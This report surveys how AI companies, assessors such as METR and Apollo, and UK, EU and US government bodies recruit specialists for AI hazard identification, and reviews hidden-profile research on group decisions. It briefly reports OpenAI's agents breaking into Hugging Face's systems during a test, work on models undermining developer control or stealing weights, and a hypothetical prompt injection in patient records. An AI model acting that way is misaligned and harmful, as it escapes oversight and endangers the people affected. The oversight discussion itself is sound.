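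METR has done reviews that cover more than one model. When it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies shared their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each company a private report, the companies decided which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. It designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals rather than at product launches, so the exercise can cover models that a company uses internally for months before anyone else sees them.

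### Individual experts

In 2023 OpenAI set up a Red Teaming Network, a pool of experts it could call on as needed. OpenAI (2023) sought people from fields including chemistry, child safety, linguistics and finance, and did not require experience with AI. It chose members for each project, paid them and often required confidentiality, sometimes indefinitely. A member might contribute as little as 5 to 10 hours in a year, which is enough time to try some ideas on one model but too little to keep up with how models change.

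Applications to OpenAI's network closed in December 2023. When OpenAI described its outside testing two years later, it mentioned structured red teaming and panels of experts but not the network. The 2026 bio bounty keeps part of the network's approach. Outside researchers take part, and the programme's staff set the challenge questions, review applications and invite experts they already know.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the company assembles a group of outside red teamers.

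Before involving anyone from outside, OpenAI's staff build threat models, which describe who could cause which harm and how. They draw on early test results, abilities they expect to have improved, past problems with the company's content rules, and the likely uses of the product. They use this work to pick areas to test and write some starting questions for each. For example, they might ask whether the AI model makes a cyberattack faster, cheaper or possible with less expertise.

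Companies then look for people with matching expertise. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and models acting autonomously or seeking power. For DALL-E 3, its image generator, it focused more on misinformation and bias. Companies can also seek a mix of ages, genders, educational backgrounds, locations and languages, since an answer that is harmful in one country may be harmless in another.

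OpenAI next decides which version of the model the group will test. An early version without safeguards reveals more of what the model can do, but it may be awkward to use, and the findings may be out of date by release. The finished product shows exactly what users will face, but some of them will already be using it by the time it is tested. Staff then provide an interface and instructions, which may let red teamers explore freely or give them fixed subjects and threat models. Red teamers record their conversations with the model, usually in a set format, and rate how serious each problem is, giving their reasons.

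Finally, OpenAI's staff work out whether each finding breaks an existing rule. If no rule covers it, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. They can also turn the experts' best prompts into automatic tests for later models, so a few hours of a specialist's time can stay useful for years.

So insiders make both the first and last decisions. Ahmad and colleagues say that internal teams generally set the initial priorities because they know how the company developed the model and see the early results. Outside experts can then narrow those priorities or add to them.

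Ahmad and colleagues also describe drawbacks of red teaming. It is expensive, and disturbing material can harm the people who read it. Experts with their own research or businesses gain an advantage from seeing a model early. As models improve, judging their answers takes more knowledge, so fewer people are qualified to do it.

### Advisory councils

OpenAI's 2025 account of its outside testing mentions two advisory groups, the Global Physician Network and the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which help guide its work on mental health and users' well-being. The account does not specify how many hours they work, what access they have to models or whether they can require changes.

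A council can help a company decide what to worry about, such as the few unwell users who don't show up in an average. But someone has to study conversations or run tests to find out whether a model harms those users, and a council that meets to give advice has to rely on what the company's staff bring to it.

| Route | Access | Time and continuity | Independence | Who decides what to examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
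| Employment | Models in development, colleagues and internal records | Continuous | Low, because of salary and equity | Managers and the specialists themselves |
| Assessor organisation | Early models, sometimes without safeguards, and selected documents | Often weeks around a release, though some reviews recur | Mixed: a separate employer, but the company often pays and approves publication | The company agrees the subject, and the assessor usually chooses the methods |
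| Paid individual expert | The versions and tools the company provides | From 5 hours a year in the 2023 network | Mixed: a career elsewhere, but the company selects, pays and imposes confidentiality | The company's staff first, with additions from the expert |
| Advisory council | Unpublished for OpenAI's groups | Unpublished | Hard to judge without published terms | Probably the company, which asks for guidance on a subject |

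### Who chooses the blind spots?

A company's choice of experts also determines which hazards it is likely to overlook, even when it acts in good faith. If the staff think a hazard is far-fetched, they won't recruit anyone who knows about it. Nobody then reports a problem, and the staff take the silence as a sign that they were right.

The usual reply is that only insiders know what is new in a model. Outsiders choosing their subjects without help could spend their few hours on last year's weaknesses and miss, for example, a large improvement in the model's ability to do long tasks. This is a good reason for employees to brief the experts and suggest where to begin, but a much weaker one for letting the company decide which professions take part, whom the experts may talk to and what they may publish. A company could brief its experts thoroughly and still reserve some of their time for their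 own questions, or let another body pick some of them.

In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations ask AI companies to admit several evaluation organisations with expertise in different areas of risk, and to let them publish their disagreements with one another or with the company's employees. The letter also asks that evaluators control what they write and have no other significant business with the company. Having different kinds of expertise matters at least as much as independence, since a completely independent team may still have no virologist.

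Independence is hard to secure in such a small field. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly because it has too few people and Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. A company has that power over every assessor it invites in, however distant the assessor's staff are socially. METR is less exposed to financial pressure, having announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

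### The pledges to embed outside evaluators

In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would check safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Sam Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI. Both companies then signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

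Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. This is hard to reconcile with the open letter's condition on other commercial business.

The companies and the evaluators disagreed most about publication. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies were worried about trade secrets, which can overlap with the facts needed to judge a model's risk. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval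 over the full text of reports. One of the sources said Anthropic's position eased within days.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR had begun work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

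A METR finding reported in November suggests why access to internal documents matters. Anthropic had said in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Readers of the public report alone could not have known how close to two the company's estimate was. Brinsa complains that readers got METR's verdict without the evidence, so they still have to take much on trust.

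OpenAI moved more slowly, and in October it fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reposted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed their account. One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, which would make any evaluator's interviews less useful.

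On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it, which is a sensible way to address blind spots. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inside of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

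The conditions are tighter than Anthropic's for METR. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, for which Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI approves the participating staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can publish results only for released models, which excludes the ones the public knows least about, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce says the pilot is not comparable to employee-like access.

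Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made the same criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It intends to follow the Transluce pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but judges that it falls short of Altman's promise. That judgement is correct on the published terms. Anthropic has come much closer to keeping its own promise, though so far with only one organisation.

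The deepest access has also gone mostly to machine-learning researchers. OpenAI's four assessors are all working on alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which are mainly machine-learning subjects. At Anthropic, METR's staff work among the people who train the models, while the outside biologists at SecureBio have the lowest of three tiers of access. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report, and it needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after that review.

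## How do government institutes obtain them?

Governments need the same specialists as AI companies, but they can't offer equity and often pay less. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) hires specialists into mixed teams. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, has a small safety unit and buys much of its specialist work from outside groups, one field at a time. The US centre that tests AI models has a far smaller budget than AISI and relies heavily on experts at other federal agencies.

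### The UK hires into mixed teams

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, who came from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to a New York Times report carried in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* divides the work on particular risks into six areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science (including chemistry and biology), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Other researchers work on problems common to all six, such as how to get a model to perform at its best in a test.

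The AI Security Institute's Chem Bio team is the best documented. *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, a vacancy that closed in September 2026, describes a team of machine-learning researchers, software engineers, virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists, biosecurity experts, generalists and people with long experience of chemical and biological weapons policy. Of the four broad groups of specialists that hazard identification needs, the team lacks only intrusion specialists, whom the institute has elsewhere.

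For this vacancy, AISI wanted one person with both hands-on experience of biological AI models, such as those that design proteins, and enough knowledge of biology to judge whether a result made scientific sense. Part of the job is to find out whether a model's success on a computer leads to anything that works in a laboratory. Applicants complete a take-home exercise and discuss it with one of AISI's current subject experts. This is a good way to add to expertise the team already has, but if the team has no toxicologist, for example, nobody on it is well placed to judge applicants in toxicology.

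Searches turned up no similar list for the Human Influence team, which studies how AI could manipulate, persuade or deceive people, or influence them without their noticing. AISI has hired social scientists, and in 2025 it published a study that found chatbots could shift people's political opinions, so the team can presumably run large experiments. The team would also need clinicians or child development specialists to recognise serious harm to a few users, but it is unclear whether it has any.

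Most offers for the Chem Bio post fall between £65,000 and £145,000, which AISI makes up from a base salary and a technical allowance. At the lowest level advertised, the base is £39,850 and the allowance is between £25,150 and £35,150. At the highest, an allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base of £74,605. The level below has the same base and a smaller allowance. AISI also pays 28.97 per cent of the base into a pension, about £21,600 a year at the top level. If the contribution were calculated on the allowance as well, it would be about £42,000.

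The top salary is worth about $195,000, which is towards the lower end of the range OpenAI advertised for its biosafety specialist, and OpenAI also offers equity. The gap is much wider in machine learning. The Star reports that many AISI employees have turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies, and that some describe their time in government as a "tour of duty". AISI may therefore find it easier to keep a virologist than a machine-learning researcher, which matters in a team where each depends on the other.

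Vetting narrows the choice further. The Chem Bio researcher must pass a Security Check, which normally requires five years' residence in the UK, and Developed Vetting, which typically requires about ten. A leading virologist who moved to Britain three years ago would probably have to wait. AISI will sponsor people who have no clearance yet, but anyone whose clearance is later lost can't keep the job. The researcher must also live in the UK, work at least nine days a fortnight and spend three days a week in the London office. Conditions vary between posts. The leader of AISI's red team, for example, is a 25-year-old American who studied at Harvard.

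In return, vetted staff can work closely with people who know about real threats. AISI's partners include the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending their computer systems, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. All three belong to the Laboratory for AI Security Research, whose other partners include the intelligence agency GCHQ and the University of Oxford, according to Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*.

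AISI's cyber research shows how these links can help identify hazards. AISI and its security partners first look for ways in which AI could cause serious harm through computer systems. They then work out which abilities a model would need, and how much skill an attacker would need to draw them out. AISI builds tests only after these steps. It had more than 80 automated tests when it published its research agenda, but found that they often understated what a skilled attacker could do with a model. So teams of cyber and AI specialists also work with the model directly to find out how little human help it needs to complete a task.

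Some AISI projects also involve more than one of its teams. Its autonomous systems researchers plan to work with the cyber team to test whether a model could break into a developer's systems and steal model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. An intrusion specialist can judge whether the attack would work, and a machine-learning researcher can study whether a model would attempt it without being told to.

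AISI has no regulatory power. Its researchers don't receive information about how companies train their leading models, so they have to infer the effects of training from the finished model or an early version. AISI also shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. There are good security reasons for this, but it means other specialists can't check AISI's lists of hazards for omissions.

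### The AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the UK government announced a separate AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, part of a £165 million biosecurity programme, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million more, mostly as credits for using their models. According to the government's description, reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the lab will be an independent non-profit and will begin by working on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster.

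The lab's work is mostly different from AISI's. The Chem Bio team studies what a model could help an attacker do and whether the safeguards would stop it, while the lab will use AI to defend against outbreaks. Better detection and treatment would also help against a natural epidemic or an attack that no hazard team had foreseen. The government does not appear to be moving money from one body to the other, since it gave AISI another £120 million in the same package, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

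But the lab's wider mission covers understanding and preventing biological threats, including those that AI makes possible, which overlaps with the Chem Bio team's work. If a scientist at the lab uses a frontier model every day to design treatments, she may well notice before anyone at AISI that the model has become much better at something dangerous. The government has not explained whom she should tell or who would then be responsible for the hazard. Its description of the lab mentions AISI only as an example of how to attract talented staff.

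Dstl will work with the lab and already works with AISI, so it could pass information between them. It also collaborates with the lab's two other main government partners, the UK Health Security Agency and the Animal and Plant Health Agency. *Disease Control* (Jarvis, 2025), an answer to a parliamentary question, describes a planned network of biosecurity centres that would formalise this collaboration. But informal contact through Dstl is a weak substitute for a rule about who investigates.

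The lab and AISI will also compete for the few people who know both biology and machine learning. The lab will depend on credits from two companies whose models create some of the risk. AISI needs the same companies' cooperation to test models before release, but the government pays for its work.

The lab should help if it concentrates on defence, because AISI was not set up to develop vaccines. If the lab built a second team to study what models can do for attackers, that work would be split between two institutions. The government could prevent most of this problem by making AISI responsible for hazards in frontier models and requiring the lab to report any it finds. The question of how to divide work between institutions will come up again. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees a clear pattern of setting up new AI institutions outside existing departments, and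 an AI Economics Institute will be one of them.

### The EU buys expertise by field

The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender from the AI Office for technical assistance on AI safety, divided into six lots. In each of the first five, contractors hold workshops to model a risk, develop tools for evaluating it, write a standard procedure and reporting template for assessing it, and monitor it as AI changes. The sixth provides software and infrastructure for testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using other programs.

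FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the first lot, on CBRN risks. According to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), its main partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, which specialises in modelling AI risks. Three subcontractors add expertise in threat modelling, CBRN threats and test engineering. Over three years, the group will produce risk scenarios and thresholds, test models against them, try to defeat safeguards, and brief the Commission on new models and incidents.

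Within that group, SecureBio (2026) will adapt existing tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones for threats that the existing tests miss. It will also compare models' scores with those of human experts.

Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, is working on sociotechnical risks, which arise when people and institutions use AI. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit and academics from Leiden and Oxford. They will provide risk models and monitoring, design a technical compliance toolkit, and carry out extra evaluations when the European Commission's AI Office needs them. The project runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026).

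Searches found no announcement of the lead contractors for the other four lots.

| Lot | Known contractors | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN | FAR.AI, SecureBio, SaferAI and three subcontractors | Scenarios, thresholds, tests, red teaming and monitoring |
| 2. Cyber offence | Not found | Risk modelling, evaluation tools, a standard procedure and monitoring |
| 3. Loss of control | Not found | As for cyber offence |
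| 4. Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; leader not found | As for cyber offence, with red teaming by FAR.AI |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group and partners | Risk modelling, assessment tools, a compliance toolkit and monitoring |
| 6. Agentic evaluation interface | Not found | Software and infrastructure for running evaluations |

A contract brings in an established group much faster than the Commission could recruit one, and SecureBio's biologists don't have to move to Brussels or join the civil service. But €9.08 million divided equally among six lots and three years is only about €500,000 per lot per year. The actual split may differ, but six organisations are working on the first lot alone, so the money probably pays for just a few full-time specialists in each field.

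The AI Office also fixed the boundaries between the fields before the contractors started looking for hazards. Its sixth lot cuts across the others, but it covers software for running tests and doesn't include looking for hazards between the fields. FAR.AI is on two lots, which may help if the people doing the two jobs talk to each other. Otherwise the AI Office's staff have to compare the contractors' work and notice where one contractor's assumptions contradict another's.

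The AI Office employed more than 140 people in 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to a reply by Commissioner Henna Virkkunen that Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the unit. The office is therefore probably better prepared to question a contractor's work on hacking than on virology. Without a virologist, officials can confirm that they have received a biology test but may not notice that it covers only part of virology.

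The Commission is recruiting for 2027 and expects to offer about 40 contract posts, including jobs for technology specialists, lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. The technology specialists it wants include social scientists, security researchers and people who combine knowledge of AI with expertise in a risk area such as CBRN or manipulation. According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), recruits will work in teams with scientific, policy and legal experts. In this respect, the design is closer to AISI's.

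Recruits to the EU's AI Office must be EU citizens. They start on one-year contracts, which the Commission can extend to a total of six years. It may also postpone or cancel the recruitment if the budget falls short. A biologist with a permanent university post might reasonably decline those terms. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, warned in 2025 that EU member states were losing technical experts to better-paid jobs at technology companies. The AI Office is recruiting from the same pool of experts.

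The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who can formally alert the AI Office if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a risk across the EU. The panel can therefore raise a hazard that no contractor was hired to look for, provided that one of its members recognises it.

The AI Office has one large advantage over AISI. Since August 2026 it has been able to require companies to provide information and, where necessary, access to their models. It can also order them to correct problems and impose fines. If its specialists think of a hazard that they can't assess from outside the company, they can investigate it without relying on the developer's voluntary cooperation.

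### The US draws on other agencies

The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report in ABC News, calls the centre "tiny" and puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. No current official headcount appears to be public.

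To make up for its small size, the centre chairs a task force of experts from across the government, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, published in November 2024, lists the founding members as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. Ten national laboratories joined as part of the Energy Department, and the National Security Agency joined as part of the Defense Department. By May 2026 the task force had participants from more than 10 agencies. Members lend their experts and equipment, develop tests together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red teaming.

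This gives a small centre access to experts it could not afford to employ. Much expertise on nuclear weapons is secret and held by staff at national laboratories, so a contractor or a university department could not supply it. CDO Magazine reported that by the time Chris Fall was director, in spring and early summer 2026, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, some unreleased, and could arrange testing in classified settings.

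The centre also uses outsiders. It gave SecureBio a contract for biological evaluations before the EU did, though the value and terms don't appear to be public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the AI company Scale published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark made through a partnership with the centre to help agencies judge the risk from AI models. Individual experts can apply for federal jobs or come as guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

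Borrowed experts still have their own agencies' work to do, and someone at the centre has to know whom to ask and how to combine their answers. Turnover among the centre's directors has made this coordination less reliable. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving NIST's director to run the centre as well, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). A bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding might make it more stable. *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee in June.

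In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think this could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials could alter or suppress its findings to suit the technology industry. The centre has stopped publishing its research, so outside specialists can no longer check it for missing hazards.

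### Cuts to biosecurity staff in Washington

Moving the centre closer to the White House would help more if the White House had its own specialists. In August 2026 The Washington Post reported that the White House had lost most of its biosecurity staff, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried in full as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). Three former officials told the Post that as many as 30 people had worked on biological security at the White House by the end of Joe Biden's presidency. The team shrank rapidly under Donald Trump, and at times nobody worked solely on biosecurity. Those who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-time worker from RAND, two CIA employees with little expertise in the field, and an Air Force doctor.

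The officials spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer the Post's questions about staffing. It said that it was strengthening biosecurity policy and that Biden's policy had been inadequate despite the number of people who worked on it. In July, NOTUS had reported a smaller fall, from 15 employees in 2024 to one, but it counted only the White House's pandemic office. NOTUS also found one biosecurity specialist at the National Security Council.

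In a response to the Post, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* agrees that the cuts are a cause for concern but points out that presidents have long organised this responsibility in different ways. A large White House team is not the only option, but the lost staff had the job of coordinating the many agencies that deal with biological dangers, and no single agency has ever been responsible for biosecurity. A government that spreads its specialists across agencies especially needs people who know what each agency is doing.

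The Post also reported that the administration had broken up parts of the Department of Homeland Security that dealt with biological threats. That department is a founding member of TRAINS. It isn't clear whether any of the people affected had worked with the task force, but the centre can't stop other agencies from cutting the experts they lend it.

### Comparing the three designs

A hypothetical model could help someone obtain dangerous biological material by winning the trust of the employees who check orders. Judging that hazard would take both a biologist, who would know why the material mattered, and a social scientist, who would know how an employee might be persuaded to skip a check.

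AISI has the best chance of finding this hazard, because its Chem Bio team includes behavioural scientists who can raise it with the virologists they work beside. AISI might still have trouble deciding whether Chem Bio, Human Influence or Criminal Misuse should own it. In the EU, the hazard falls under both the CBRN and the manipulation lots, and each contractor could reasonably leave it to the other. The American task force can call on excellent biologists, but persuasion is not among the areas that NIST named for it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also directs the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, so a hazard that nobody has demonstrated yet could get little attention.

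| | UK AISI | EU AI Office | US centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of specialists | Its own staff | Contractors for each field, and a growing staff | Other agencies, with some contractors |
| Main strength | Different specialists work together every day | Legal power to demand information and access | Classified knowledge and national laboratories |
| Likely gaps | Between its risk teams, and between AISI and newer bodies | Between lots, and between contractors and officials | Between agencies, especially after staff cuts |
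| Main constraint | Vetting, pay and voluntary access to models | Small contracts and short-term jobs | A small budget and unstable leadership |

AISI's design is the best of the three for finding hazards that involve several fields, but it is also the most expensive, and a smaller country might not find enough specialists who could pass the vetting. The EU could get some of the same benefit cheaply by paying its contractors to meet and compare their assumptions, and by making an official responsible for any hazards they find that no single contract lot covers. The US has the deepest expertise in some subjects, but it needs a stable group of people to combine it.

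Buying from outside groups also creates a shared dependence that no government can see from its own contracts alone. SecureBio has worked on biological evaluations for the American centre, is doing so for the EU, and is reviewing part of Anthropic's risk report. Choosing SecureBio is sensible each time because few organisations have its experience, but if its biologists overlook something, both governments and the company could miss it.

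## What happens when specialists from different fields work on one analysis?

Specialists can meet without combining what they know, because people in meetings tend to talk about what everyone present already knows. A fact that only one person knows may never come up, or may come up once and get no reply. This is a serious problem for a hazard team, which recruits each specialist for what the others don't know.

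### The hidden-profile experiment

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked 228 students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. The students read about the candidates alone and then discussed them in groups of four. Candidate A had the best profile, with eight good points, four bad ones and four neutral ones. Candidates B and C each had four good points, four bad ones and eight neutral ones.

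In 18 of the groups, every member read everything about all three candidates. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones. Each member's two were different, so the four members together had all eight. In some of these groups, the descriptions made B look best to everyone. In the rest, half the members read descriptions favouring B and half read descriptions favouring C. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because the best answer appears only if members tell one another the facts that each alone holds.

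Eighty-three per cent of the fully informed groups chose A. Only 18 per cent of the 38 other groups that reached a decision did so, although the instructions had warned everyone that their colleagues might know things they didn't. Discussion often made the choices worse. Where the descriptions favoured B, his support rose from 61 per cent of members before the discussion to 75 per cent after it. After the discussion, members remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had known from the start, but no more of his bad points.

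Stasser and Titus expected groups split between B and C to argue more and so discover A, but the groups didn't. All seven of the partly informed groups that chose A had at least two members who preferred him before anyone spoke. A hazard team therefore can't assume that disagreement will bring out what its members know.

### A small example with three specialists

Suppose a company has built an AI assistant that summarises patients' records and drafts prescriptions for a hospital. A toxicologist, an intrusion specialist and a human-factors researcher meet to decide whether to release it. They know five relevant facts between them.

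| Fact | Favours | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor signs every prescription | Release | All three |
| The assistant made few mistakes in the company's tests | Release | All three |
| For a few drugs, a slightly high dose can kill | Delay | Toxicologist |
| Text hidden in a document from outside can alter the assistant's summary | Delay | Intrusion specialist |
| Doctors stop opening the original records once the summaries have proved reliable | Delay | Human-factors researcher |

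The specialists all know the same two reasons to release the assistant, and each knows a different reason to wait. If they discuss only the facts they all know, they will agree to release it, and each will probably take the others' agreement as a sign that her own worry was minor. Together they have three reasons to wait, which combine into a hazard that none of them describes alone. Someone outside the hospital could cause a fatal dose that a doctor signs without checking. The human-factors researcher's fact also weakens one of the reasons for release, since a signature offers little protection if the doctor has read only the summary.

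The common facts dominate because more people can mention them. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 50 per cent chance of mentioning it, independently of the others. A fact that all three know then has an 87.5 per cent chance of coming up (1 − 0.5³), while the chance that all three private facts come up is only 12.5 per cent (0.5³). Adding three colleagues who know only the common facts would raise the first figure to 98 per cent and leave the second unchanged. If a better procedure gave each private fact a 90 per cent chance of coming up, all three would come up 73 per cent of the time.

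### How strong the effect is, and why it happens

*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had full information, a result that *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* also cites. Groups mentioned more common facts than private ones by about two standard deviations, which is a very large difference in psychology. Larger groups typically talked for longer and spent more of the discussion on common facts, but did not necessarily bring out more private ones.

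Lu and colleagues also found that decisions were better when groups mentioned more of the private facts available to them, and that this mattered more than the share of the conversation spent on private facts. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three decided which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Only the amount of private information discussed affected the quality of the decision. So a team chair who hears an hour of well-informed talk about facts everyone already knew has learned little about whether the team has found the hazard.

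Chance explains part of the pattern, as in the hospital example, and social reward adds to it. In *Mutual Enhancement*, Wittenbaum, Hubbell and Zuckerman found across three experiments that people judge one another more favourably for mentioning facts they both know. A virologist who mentions a fact nobody else knows gets no such encouragement. Repetition is another cause. According to *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, people fail to correct for having heard the same argument several times, so they can count one shared fact more than once.

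Even if members exchanged every relevant fact, almost half of groups would probably still miss the hidden answer, because people weigh new facts in favour of the option they already prefer. The three specialists should therefore see all five facts before forming a view on release.

Most of these experiments used students and information that the researchers had handed out. In *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons instead let senior business executives gather their own information about job candidates. Despite their experience and the more natural task, the executives still mentioned common facts most and private facts least, though apparently for different reasons than laboratory groups. Remedies developed with students may therefore not work the same way for professionals.

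*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups. Teams that shared more information performed better in every kind of task examined, but teams whose members differed more from one another shared less. A hazard team needs members with different knowledge, so it has to work against this tendency. Structured discussion increased sharing, and in these studies the structure could be as simple as telling members to go through all the information before deciding, or using a format that made everyone contribute.

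### Knowing who knows what, and being able to talk to them

Members of an established team don't need to share all their colleagues' knowledge if they know whom to ask. Psychologists call this division of knowledge a transactive memory system. For example, one member remembers the chemistry, another remembers the network design, and each knows when to consult the other.

In an experiment by Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), groups that had trained together to assemble a radio remembered more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes than groups whose members had trained separately. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) combined 65 studies of how teams organise their knowledge, including studies of transactive memory, and found that teams with better-organised knowledge performed better. Much of that evidence is correlational, and success may also lead people to think more highly of their colleagues'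 expertise.

Familiarity helps with hidden profiles in particular. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve. Groups of strangers were the most likely to name the right suspect when everyone had all the clues, but groups in which at least two people knew each other did best when each member held different critical clues. Strangers tended to add up opinions, while people who knew each other pooled their information. This favours standing teams, such as the AI Security Institute's Chem Bio team, over panels that meet for an afternoon.

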